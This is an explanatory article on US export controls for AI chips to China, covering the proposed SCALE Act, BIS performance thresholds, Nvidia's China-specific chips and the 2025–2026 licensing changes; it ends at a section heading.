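# The SCALE Act: a proposed moving limit on US AI chip exports to China

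## How the United States limited AI chip sales to China up to mid-2025

The *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act, is a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives that would limit American exports of artificial intelligence (AI) chips based on what China can make for itself. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, introduced it on 15 April 2026. The Commerce Department would assess China's chips, publish the metrics it uses, and set a limit on exports at least once a year. It would refuse to license any chip more than 10 percent better than the best one China produces in volume, meaning enough to meet a quarter of yearly demand from buyers in China and a few other adversary countries. It would also refuse by default any sale that would raise those countries' total AI hardware above 5 percent of the American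 total.

A limit that moves every year would differ from the approach the United States has taken since October 2022. It has controlled chip sales to China mainly with fixed numerical limits, which change only when officials rewrite the regulation. Officials rewrote it once, in October 2023, after Nvidia, the American company that dominates the AI chip market, had designed products to fit just under the first limits. Nvidia then designed another chip to fit under the new limits.

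### Licences, denials and the Entity List

Most American limits on chip exports work through licences. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, keeps a list of sensitive goods called the Commerce Control List. Each entry describes the technical features of the products it covers and the destinations that require a licence. AI chips come under entry 3A090, and the computers that contain them under 4A090. A company that wants to ship such a chip to China must apply to BIS and name the buyer and the intended use. A chip that falls below the technical thresholds generally needs no licence, so a great deal of money depends on where BIS sets them.

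Under BIS's "foreign direct product" rules, a chip from a factory abroad, such as one in Taiwan, can also need an American licence if it was made with American software or equipment.

The review policy that BIS attaches to the entry determines how officials treat an application. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse it unless the applicant shows good reason to approve it, whereas under a policy of denial they refuse it regardless. The SCALE Act would apply a policy of denial to chips above the moving limit and a presumption of denial to sales that breach the 5 percent total. Gentler policies include case-by-case review and a presumption of approval, and BIS can move a product from one policy to another without changing the technical limits.

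The Entity List restricts sales to foreign companies and other bodies that the government believes are involved, or could become involved, in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy. Sellers need a licence to supply them with listed goods and some others. The first Trump administration relied mostly on this list and added the telecoms and chip company Huawei to it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The list's weakness is that it covers only the buyers it names. Changxin Memory Technologies, which leads China's effort to make the fast memory that AI chips need, was not on it in September 2025 and could still buy American chipmaking equipment. The Entity List applies independently of the technical limits, and the SCALE Act would not change that. Even a chip below the bill's limit would remain subject to the restrictions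 on listed buyers, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act To Create Objective Chip Export Standards* (2026).

### Measuring a chip

BIS measures a chip's computing speed by its total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

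MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate computations the chip can do per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these operations make up nearly all of a neural network's computation. By industry convention each one counts as two operations, hence the 2. The bit length is the number of bits in each number being multiplied. Data sheets usually give the speed in trillions of operations per second with the doubling already done, so in practice one multiplies that figure by the bit length.

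Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market in 2023. The Architects' Tech Alliance's *Analysis of Nvidia's China-Specific Cut-Down GPUs* lists it at 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 296 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Multiplying each speed by its bit length gives the same score (148 × 16 = 296 × 8 = 2,368), because a chip of this kind does about twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long. If a chip's scores differ between bit lengths, BIS uses the highest. BIS also excludes the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros, which manufacturers often advertise.

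TPP does not measure how quickly data reaches the processor. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip moves data to and from its own memory, and it matters most for inference, which means running a trained model to answer questions. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which chips exchange data with one another. It matters most in training, when a company splits one large model across thousands of chips that must constantly share results. A chip can be strong on one of these three metrics and weak on another, and Nvidia has taken advantage of this in its designs for China.

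### From a sliding scale to a fixed line

Before 2022, American officials thought about the technology gap in relative terms. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told a technology conference on 16 September 2022 that the older approach was a "sliding scale", under which the United States needed to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its competitors (Sullivan 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He said that this no longer fitted the strategic environment, and that the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

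The sliding scale was a kind of moving limit. It let China buy chips two generations behind the best American ones, so the limit rose when American companies released a better chip. The SCALE Act's limit would also move, but it would follow Chinese production instead of the American frontier. Sullivan replaced the sliding scale with the aim of keeping a lead "as large as possible", which follows neither and gives officials no numerical limit.

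Sullivan also had a reason to want ambitious controls in the technology restrictions that the United States and its allies had put on Russia earlier that year. He said they had forced Russia to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment, and he took this as evidence that export controls could wear an adversary down over time, in addition to their preventive role. The dishwasher anecdote is too little evidence for that claim, and Russia in wartime is a poor guide to a country with its own chip industry. But Sullivan's reasoning explains why the numerical limits that followed were meant to hurt China.

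They came three weeks later. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the agency required a licence to send China any chip that met two conditions together:

- an interconnect bandwidth of 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting all traffic in and out of the chip except to ordinary memory; and
- a processing score of 4,800 or more, on a forerunner of the TPP formula.

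BIS noted that a chip would reach the 4,800 threshold at 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or 600 trillion at 8 bits. Most applications for chips above the threshold would face a presumption of denial. The agency justified this on military grounds, writing that China was using advanced computing to design and test weapons, including nuclear ones, and to speed up battlefield decisions. It also cited China's use of advanced computing to surveil its own citizens.

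BIS set both the 4,800 limit and the interconnect limit just low enough to cover Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip in AI data centres. Nvidia publishes a speed of 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the A100, which gives it a score of 4,992 (312 × 16). Its interconnect ran at 600 gigabytes per second.

### The A800 and the H800

Since a chip needed a licence only if it crossed both thresholds, a designer could avoid the requirement by reducing interconnect speed while keeping full processing speed. Nvidia did this almost immediately. Lee (2022), in *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, reported for Reuters on 7 November, a month after the rule, that Chinese server makers were already advertising a chip called the A800. A distributor's specifications showed chip-to-chip transfers at 400 gigabytes per second, down from the A100's 600. Nvidia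 said that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. The second claim mattered legally because the BIS rule also covered chips that "are programmable to have" the restricted bandwidth.

Nvidia warned in August 2022 that the new controls put about $400 million of quarterly sales at risk. Fortune (2023) later described the A800 as chief executive Jensen Huang's solution to that problem.

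The following March, Nvidia did the same with the H100, the A100's far more powerful successor. Reuters' *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800* named Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent as users of the new version, the H800. Nvidia would not say exactly how it differed from the original, but Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China, called H800* reported that its interconnect speed was cut by about half.

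Wayne Lam, an analyst at the research firm CCS Insight, told Lee that the slower interconnect was a clear downgrade for a data centre where thousands of chips work together. *Wafer Wars*, by the consultancy SemiAnalysis, had another year of evidence and judged that performance in actual AI applications was nearly identical, and that Nvidia had shipped hundreds of thousands of the two chips to China. These assessments can both be true, since the penalty depends on how often a job requires the chips to exchange data and on how well engineers schedule those exchanges. But BIS's view was close to SemiAnalysis's. It wrote in October 2023 that it had learned of chips outside the rule that offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

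### The October 2023 revision

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded by dropping interconnect bandwidth from the test. In its press statement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), BIS presented the change as one of several to close loopholes. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now required a licence. This covered the A800 and the H800. According to SemiAnalysis, it also covered several chips from Nvidia's competitors, including Intel's Gaudi 2 and AMD's MI250X.

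Buyers can get around a limit on each chip's speed by ordering more of a slower chip. BIS therefore added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres. BIS meant it to cover small, efficient chips that could match a restricted chip if enough of them were combined. This created a two-tier system for chips designed or marketed for data centres.

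| What a seller to China had to do | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain a licence, against a presumption of denial | 4,800 or more | any |
| Obtain a licence, against a presumption of denial | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Notify BIS and wait up to 25 days | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Notify BIS and wait up to 25 days | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

For chips in the notification tier, BIS and other agencies could allow the sale or require a licence. Consumer chips, such as gaming graphics cards, were exempt from these controls if their TPP was below 4,800.

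The agency also clarified how to calculate the score. Companies had complained that the 2022 wording allowed more than one method. That wording defined bit length by the longest number going into or coming out of an operation. Chips commonly multiply 8-bit numbers and keep the running total in 32 bits, so someone reading the rule literally could have calculated a score four times too high. The 2023 definition counts only the numbers that go into the multiplication.

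BIS also extended the licence requirement to sales anywhere in the world if the buyer had its headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo, because Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. BIS did not yet restrict Chinese companies from renting American-owned chips over a network, but it asked for public comments on the subject.

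### The H20

Under the limits in the table, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 2,400 could avoid even the notification tier only if its density was under 1.6. That would take more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon (2,400 divided by 1.6), nearly twice the largest single piece that factories can print. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 only needed a density below 3.2, which takes about 750 square millimetres and so fits on a single piece. The most powerful chip that Nvidia could in practice sell to China without a licence or notification therefore had a TPP just short of 2,400, on a very large piece of silicon.

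The H20's TPP is 2,368, or 99 percent of that ceiling. It needs an area of more than 740 square millimetres to keep its density below 3.2, and it uses the same large design as the H100. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores* reported that only 78 of the design's 144 processor blocks were active. BIS counts the whole area of a modern logic chip, including parts that the manufacturer has switched off. Switching off blocks therefore lowers the density score, which helped the H20 stay within a limit that BIS had added to prevent workarounds.

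The rule cut the total processing performance (TPP) of the best chip China could legally buy without a licence by 85 percent, from about 15,800 for the H800 (the same as the H100) to 2,368 for the H20. This made the H20 a poor chip for training large models.

For inference, however, SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* found that the H20, one of the new designs for China, ran language models over 20 percent faster than the H100. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* reported that the H20 produced 20 percent more tokens (words or pieces of words) per second than the H100 at peak, and had 25 percent less delay between tokens when serving few users at once.

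The cut-down H20 can generate text faster than the original H100 when serving few users, because speed then depends mainly on how fast the chip reads its memory. To produce each token, a chip must read the model's parameters from memory (all of them, in a simple design) and do about two operations with each. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters of 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes. The H20 reads memory at 4.0 terabytes per second, so one pass takes 17.5 milliseconds. The calculations, 140 billion operations at 296 trillion per second, take less than half a millisecond. With a single user, the processor therefore spends about 97 percent of its time waiting for data, and even a considerably slower processor would make little difference. The H100 reads memory at 3.35 terabytes per second, which makes the H20 about 19 percent faster on this calculation, close to what SemiAnalysis and ChinaTalk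 report. The advantage shrinks as more users share each pass through memory, because the chip does more arithmetic for the same amount of reading, so a busy commercial service would benefit less.

Nvidia also gave the H20 an interconnect speed of 900 gigabytes per second, 50 percent above the 2022 limit. The 2023 revision allowed this because BIS had removed interconnect speed from the test.

Set side by side, the chips show Nvidia giving up whichever quality BIS was measuring and keeping or restoring the rest.

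| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Licence for China under the 2022 rule? | Under the 2023 rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | yes | yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | no | yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | yes | yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | about half the H100's | no | yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | no | no, until April 2025 |

The lesson that Moolenaar's bill draws is to measure more things. It would require metrics for processing power, interconnect bandwidth and memory together.

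### How a fixed number ages

Even a well-chosen number goes out of date, and it does so from two directions.

The 4,800 TPP threshold was 96 percent of the A100's score when BIS set it, but only 30 percent of the score of the H100, released one generation later. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the H100 and H200 at almost ten times the current threshold, which is correct for the 1,600 threshold that applies to chips this dense. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the H200 has over six times the H20's processing power. Nvidia claims that its newer Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times more performance per megawatt than the previous Blackwell generation, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, though a gain per megawatt does not translate directly into TPP.

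On Sullivan's terms, a fixed limit is attractive because it lets the American lead grow every year without any official having to act. It looks like a fault only to someone who wants American companies to keep a share of the Chinese market.

Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* estimates that the memory bandwidth of Chinese chips rose by about 24 percent a year from 2017 to 2025, compared with roughly 13 percent for chips from elsewhere. At that rate, the bandwidth of Chinese chips nearly doubles in three years. If BIS had set a memory bandwidth limit in October 2022 equal to that of the best Chinese chip, the limit would have been about half of what Chinese companies could buy at home by October 2025. By then it would have kept American sellers out while denying Chinese buyers very little.

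Huawei is gaining on Nvidia in memory bandwidth, but these growth rates don't establish when it will catch up. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B200 has almost double the memory bandwidth of Huawei's Ascend 910C, and suggests that parity could come as soon as the next generation of chips if the rapid improvement continues. At the two average growth rates alone, closing that gap would take about seven years. Epoch AI also identifies American controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI chips use, as an obstacle for Huawei.

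Alan Estevez, who ran BIS when it wrote both rules, said in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* that export controls have a purpose but that it is "going to degrade over time", and that a country has to keep advancing its own technology to stay ahead. On that view, the controls are meant to slow a competitor down, and the 2022 rules did so. This is a reasonable defence of the policy, but it leaves open who should notice when a given limit has stopped working, and how soon. The rules as Estevez left them set no schedule for checking.

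### The H20 in 2025: a licence, a reversal and a share of the revenue

By early 2025, more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, were awaiting export to ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese companies, according to the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem*. In processing power alone, they equal roughly 200,000 H200s. The 2022 and 2023 thresholds did not limit this total because they applied to each chip individually. BIS had a separate rule against supplying chips for supercomputers in China above a certain size, and the Institute for Progress argued that Tencent had very likely broken it by installing H20s in a facility that trained a large model. But a rule about how buyers in China use chips is much harder to enforce than a rule about which chips can be shipped to them.

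BIS had tried once to limit quantity. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and gave most of them an allocation of total computing power. China was in the bottom tier, where export license applications faced a presumption of denial. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May.

Meanwhile, in April 2025, the new administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China. Neither the chip nor the thresholds in the 2023 rule had changed, but BIS can impose requirements on particular companies as well as write general regulations. It used that power to stop exports of a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rule by a margin of about one percent.

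In July, amid trade talks with China, the administration used the same discretion when it agreed to let sales resume. That month BIS also lifted a new licence requirement on American chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American companies, according to the Congressional Research Service. BIS was reportedly holding back other export controls during the tariff talks. In August it approved sales of the H20 and a comparable AMD chip, the MI308, in return for 15 percent of the proceeds going to the U.S. government. If every H20 in the Institute for Progress' count had been sold at the estimated price, the government would have received about $2.4 billion.

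The legal basis for that payment is doubtful. The Constitution bars the federal government from taxing exports, though it allows user fees, and a federal statute bars BIS from charging fees to consider or issue export licences. The Congressional Research Service raised both issues for Congress without settling either. It also reported some former officials' complaint that the government was trading national security decisions for revenue and trade concessions, after years of American negotiators refusing to discuss export controls with China on such terms.

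Moolenaar opposed the resumption. In August 2025, the House Select Committee on China said in *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI* that chips like the H20 outperformed anything China mass produced. That ranking depends heavily on whether one compares memory or processing speed. The same month, Moolenaar wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to propose a "rolling technical threshold" tied to what China could make.

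## August 2025: Moolenaar proposes a limit tied to Chinese chip production

Moolenaar's letter to Lutnick, dated 25 August 2025, proposed that American companies sell China chips no more than marginally better than the best one China can make itself "at a commercially relevant scale". He also wanted to hold China's total computing power to 10 percent of the American total. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) published the letter the next day. (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party, and this is the formal name of the committee Moolenaar chairs.)

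In a 27 June letter to Lutnick, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) had recommended a stricter goal than the August proposal: "0% of advanced U.S. compute [computing power] falling into PRC hands". The moving limit first appeared on 18 July, when Moolenaar objected to the resumption of H20 sales. Writing for the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), he asked the Commerce Department for a "floating technical benchmark" slightly above current Chinese capability. He argued that people were comparing the H20 with other American chips when they should compare it with what Chinese buyers could get at home in quantity.

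In a speech later that month, he added a commercial argument, that such a limit would let American companies "retain market share, shape software ecosystems and set global AI norms", according to Nextgov's *Resuming NVIDIA's AI chip sales to China could weaken US leadership* (2025). Moolenaar had moved from keeping American chips out of China in June to setting terms for their sale in August. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a chip just above Huawei's level is hardly advanced by American standards.

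### What the letter proposed

Moolenaar wanted export controls to keep China dependent on American hardware, protect American chip companies and limit China's AI. Selling chips to China helps with the first two goals but hurts the third. He proposed allowing sales but keeping the chips only slightly better than Chinese ones. Even "moderately better" chips, he wrote, would undermine the American companies that develop AI or rent out computing power, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. His proposal depends on the difference between a marginal improvement and a moderate one, but he did not quantify either. The SCALE Act later set the margin at 10 percent.

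BIS would define the limit with four measurements: total processing performance (TPP), performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. Moolenaar wrote that BIS already used all four to control AI chips. But BIS's general limit for chips, as revised in October 2023, uses only the first two.

He didn't explain how to combine the four measurements, and the choice would determine whether the H20 could be exported. By his account in July, the H20's lead over Chinese chips was greatest in memory. It was behind in processing speed. Harithas (2025) puts Huawei's Ascend 910B at 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, which at 16 bits is a TPP of 4,480 to 6,400, against 2,368 for the H20. A rule that a chip must stay within the limit on every measurement would block the H20 because of its memory, but the chip would pass easily if BIS looked only at processing.

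BIS would set the limit using the intelligence agencies' annual assessment of how good China's chips are and how many it can make. Moolenaar said the agencies should have medium or high confidence in their findings, but did not say what BIS should do in a year when they had less, which could easily happen. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, predicts that China will hide both its weaknesses and its strengths. The United States might learn of major Chinese advances one or two years late. The limit would then be too low, and American companies would lose sales that the policy meant to allow. China could also loosen the limit by exaggerating its progress, although the requirement of commercial scale would make this harder.

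Moolenaar intended the 10 percent cap on total computing power to prevent what he called "death by a thousand sub‑threshold chips". BIS would add up the chips China makes and imports, and could refuse a licence based on how much the sale would add to the total. The bill has a similar test, set at 5 percent.

Moolenaar wanted the same technical limit to apply to chips that Chinese customers rent from American cloud companies. Renting was a large gap in the controls. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had "unfettered access" to chips outside China through cloud companies, according to *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025). Harithas expected ByteDance to lease 628 megawatts of data centre capacity in Malaysia by 2027. Under Moolenaar's plan, cloud companies would check who their customers were, log the jobs they ran, and restrict military users and anyone in China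 trying to train a frontier model. But he wrote only of American cloud companies, and much of ByteDance's Malaysian capacity comes from DayOne, formerly the Chinese company GDS.

Finally, Moolenaar proposed giving American buyers priority over Chinese ones, because China had shown that it would pay far above the market price for strategic technology. He did not say how this would work. In early September the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) objected to a priority rule in a separate proposal, the GAIN AI Act, which would make sellers certify that they had put American buyers first. The association argued that virtually no company could certify this, so the government would deny licences for a wide range of commercial chips.

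### 200,000 chips against 14 million

To show how little China could make for itself, Moolenaar wrote that Huawei could manufacture at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025, while American companies were deploying around 14 million AI chips that year, or 70 times as many. China was far behind, but the two figures measure different things and make the gap look larger than it was.

He attributed the 200,000 to Lutnick's testimony before a Senate appropriations subcommittee on 4 June. The transcript, Rev's *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*, shows that Lutnick's remark was much less precise. Senator Chris Coons asked how many advanced chips China would make that year and mentioned a Financial Times report of fewer than 400,000. Lutnick replied that it was "probably closer to 200,000". Neither man mentioned Huawei in that exchange.

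The formal estimate came eight days later from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for BIS. He told a House subcommittee that Huawei's capacity to produce Ascend chips in 2025 would be "at or below 200,000", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that Kessler also warned against "a false sense of security", because China was catching up quickly. Moolenaar correctly attributed the estimate to Kessler in July, but left the warning out of both letters.

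Moolenaar's footnote for the 14 million figure cites CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* but gives the wrong authors and a date of July 2024, six months before the Biden administration issued the rule that the paper is about. Harithas wrote the paper in February 2025. It cites a SemiAnalysis projection that American AI labs and large cloud companies would deploy 14.3 million AI chips in the United States. The same sentence gives SemiAnalysis's projection for China, 1.8 million Huawei Ascend chips by the end of 2025. Moolenaar used the American figure and replaced the Chinese one with an estimate one-ninth as large.

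The two figures also cover different periods. According to the breakdown in Harithas's companion paper, *Securing the AGI Laurel*, the 14.3 million is the total American stock at the end of 2025, including Google's and Amazon's own chips, while the 200,000 is one company's production in one year. For China, Harithas counts a comparable stock of about 4.6 million: 790,000 A800s and H800s, 1.9 million H20s and similar chips, and 1.9 million from Huawei. He leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use in foreign clouds.

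The American figure also doesn't measure American manufacturing, because it counts chips in use wherever they were made. Lutnick told Coons that the United States was making 200,000 wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips, against a demand of 10 million.

| Comparison for 2025 | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moolenaar: American stock against Huawei's yearly output | 14 million | 200,000 | 70 to 1 |
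| Harithas: American stock against Huawei chips | 14.3 million | 1.8 million | 8 to 1 |
| Harithas: all AI chips in each country | 14.3 million | 4.6 million | 3 to 1 |
| Council on Foreign Relations: computing power of Nvidia's and Huawei's yearly output | 100 | 5 | 20 to 1 |

The last row is the fairest test of Moolenaar's point because it compares Huawei's output with Nvidia's and accounts for chip quality. The Council on Foreign Relations assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, four times Kessler's estimate, and still estimated that Huawei would produce only 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. It expected that share to fall to 2 percent by 2027. So Moolenaar was right that China could not quickly replace American chips, though his own figures were poor evidence for it.

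Some of the disagreement about Huawei's output may come from where its chips were made. In December 2025, Moolenaar wrote that the evidence suggested Huawei's flagship chip came from Taiwan and South Korea (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar: U.S. Winning the AI Race*, 2025). In August, he had named the Ascend 910C as China's leading chip in both quality and quantity. If its main components came from abroad, it is a doubtful basis for a limit tied to what China "can produce domestically", and the limit might have to start from a weaker chip.

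Moolenaar also cited a Financial Times report that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, had failed to train its latest model on Huawei chips because of persistent technical problems. He concluded that Chinese developers would have no viable alternative to American chips for the foreseeable future. One failed training effort is weak evidence for that conclusion. Running a finished model is different from training one and usually easier, so DeepSeek's failure is little evidence of how well Huawei chips can run models.

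Harithas's counts allow a rough estimate of China's position under the 10 percent cap. China's 4.6 million chips are 32 percent of the American number, so its total computing power would have been under the cap only if its average chip had less than about 31 percent of the power of the average American one (10 divided by 32). That is plausible, because an H20 has 15 percent of an H100's TPP, but China also had some H800s, which match the H100. The result would have depended on the exact mix of chips and on whether BIS counted those already in the country, which Moolenaar didn't specify.

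Harithas doubts that national totals are the right measure. He thinks the important question is whether China can gather enough chips in one place for at least one company to match the leading American labs. Ten percent of the American stock would equal about 1.4 million average American chips, and the largest American training cluster he cites had around 100,000. China could stay under the cap and still build a cluster of that size. He expects this to change by 2030 if a single frontier model comes to need millions of chips, and a cap on the total would then matter much more.

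### Three ways to anchor a limit

Moolenaar contrasted his plan with limits tied to American technology, such as selling China "our fourth best chip" or one with half the performance of the leading edge. A third option is a fixed limit, which BIS has used since 2022. An example with invented numbers shows how the three limits differ.

Suppose the best American chip scores 370 and the best chip that China makes in volume scores 100. American companies release one new chip a year, each 50 percent better than the last, while the Chinese chip improves by 20 percent a year. The fourth-best American chip is always the one that was best three years earlier, and at the start it scores 110. Officials could set the limit at whichever American chip is currently fourth-best, fix it at 110, or keep it 10 percent above the Chinese chip. All three limits start at 110.

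| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best American chip | 370 | 555 | 833 | 1,249 |
| Best Chinese chip made in volume | 100 | 120 | 144 | 173 |
| Limit at the fourth-best American chip | 110 | 164 | 247 | 370 |
| Fixed limit | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Limit 10 percent above the Chinese chip | 110 | 132 | 158 | 190 |

Within a year, the Chinese chip passes the fixed limit, and American companies can sell China only something worse. With the limit at the fourth-best American chip, China can buy a chip more than twice as good as its own by year 3, which is the outcome Moolenaar wanted to avoid. His limit keeps the exportable American chip 10 percent ahead of the Chinese one throughout, while it falls from 30 percent to 15 percent of the performance of the best American chip.

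That result depends on American chips improving faster than Chinese ones, which they probably are in processing power. In testimony published by the Hudson Institute in 2026, David Feith estimated that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

Chinese chips are improving faster than American ones in memory bandwidth, by an estimated 24 percent a year against 13 percent, according to Epoch AI. At those rates, a limit that starts at 110 and follows American chips would reach 159 after three years, when the best Chinese chip would be at 191. Moolenaar's limit would be at 210, the loosest of the three. If China kept gaining for long enough, his limit would stop restricting anything, which is reasonable for a policy meant to deny China only what it cannot make.

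Chinese chips can also get worse from one year to the next. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that Huawei planned a 2026 chip that was less powerful than its best 2025 chip. Moolenaar didn't say whether the limit should fall in such a year.

Fixed limits on total computing power also become outdated, because they allow fewer chips as chips improve. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration allowed many countries a total equal to 49,901 H100s through 2027. Harithas calculated that this would allow only about 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips, and perhaps 6,400 chips of the kind available in 2027. A fixed limit on the number of chips instead allows more computing power as chips improve. The committee warned of this in its June letter about a reported quota of 500,000 chips a year for the United Arab Emirates.

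The 10 percent cap avoids both problems because it follows the American total. But when China's industry grows by making better chips, the cap leaves less room for imports even as the limit on each chip rises. Suppose the American total is 1,000 units, so China may have 100. If China makes 40, American companies can sell it 60. If China then doubles its output to 80 with better chips, American companies can sell it better chips too, but only 20 units.

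### First reactions

Industry and security groups disagreed about the plan within days. A technology group praised it and urged the administration to quickly replace the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Inside Trade's *Moolenaar AI chip export idea eyed cautiously; groups await 'diffusion rule' successor* (2025). Security advocates again called for a strict ban on such sales, close to the committee's own position in June. Inside Trade also quoted a sceptical comment about trying to create a "long-term, easily controllable dependency that China desperately wants to avoid".

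Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* had already raised a different objection to the July version, that China's military does not have to use mass-produced chips and could rely on better ones made in small numbers. A limit based on volume production would then underestimate what the military has. This matters most for weapons and other systems that need only a few chips, which export limits of any kind would do little to stop. Training a large model takes tens of thousands of chips, so the volume China can produce is the right measure for that purpose.

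## December 2025 to March 2026: H200 sales are allowed, and the dependence argument is tested

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its H200, which is far more powerful than the H20. The U.S. government would take a 25 percent fee, and AMD could sell its comparable MI325X on the same terms, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. The announcement followed a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, according to the Reuters report *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026).

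The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out the decision five weeks later. Jeffrey Kessler had warned Congress in June that China was catching up quickly. In a BIS press release, he said that H200 sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Moolenaar had also argued that sales could keep China dependent on American hardware, but he made that argument only for chips marginally better than China's own.

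### The January rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the licence requirement for these chips but changed how officials judge applications. A chip now gets case-by-case review instead of a presumption of denial if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Applicants must report interconnect bandwidth, but the rule sets no ceiling on it.

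AMD's MI325X is closer to both ceilings than Nvidia's H200. AMD lists the MI325X's speed as about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 20,900. AMD lists its memory bandwidth as 6,000 gigabytes per second. The H200 is about a quarter below each ceiling.

To get case-by-case review, the exporter has to certify that it meets a list of conditions. It must show that sales to China will not delay any existing or new order from American customers for any of its advanced chips, or divert factory capacity that could make similar or better chips for American users. Read literally, these conditions are demanding, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips with closely related processes, and capacity used for one could often have gone to the other.

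A second condition is that China and Macau together may receive no more than half as much of a product as American users have received. BIS's introduction to the rule measures this in shipments and the regulation itself uses total TPP, but the two measures are equivalent for a single product. The count starts with the product's first American sale. Nvidia therefore could not sell another chip designed only for China, like the H20, under this policy, because a chip with no American sales would have a limit of zero.

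The cap is loose in other respects. American companies had been buying H200s since 2024, so China's allowance was large from the start. The cap also applies to each product separately, so China could buy half as many H200s as American users had bought, and half as many MI325Xs. Moolenaar, by contrast, wanted to limit China's total computing power to 10 percent of America's.

An independent laboratory must test samples from every shipment, inside the United States, to confirm the exporter's declared processing speed, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial stake in the deal, and BIS can disqualify it at any time.

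Testing the chips in the United States also helps the government collect its 25 percent. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the new policy covers only exports from the United States, and shipments to China from other countries still face a presumption of denial (Covington, 2026). Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips into the United States first, where they incur a 25 percent tariff. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the government raised its semiconductor tariffs alongside the rule and used the same performance thresholds. A tariff on imports avoids the constitutional objection to the H20 deal, at least in form.

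The remaining conditions concern the customer. The chips may not go to military or intelligence users or to companies on the Entity List, and those users may not access them remotely either. The Chinese buyer must describe its physical security and how it screens its own customers. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. A buyer that rents out the chips needs BIS's agreement to pass the weights of a model trained on them (the numbers that make up the finished model) to anyone it has not disclosed. BIS promised to check relevant parts of these certifications routinely. But most of the information comes from the Chinese buyer, and American officials have few ways to verify what happens inside a Chinese data centre.

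ByteDance could apply under the new policy to install H200s in China, where American officials have the least visibility. Oddly, it still faced a presumption of denial if it wanted to buy the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia.

### The H200 against the H20 and Huawei's Ascend 910C

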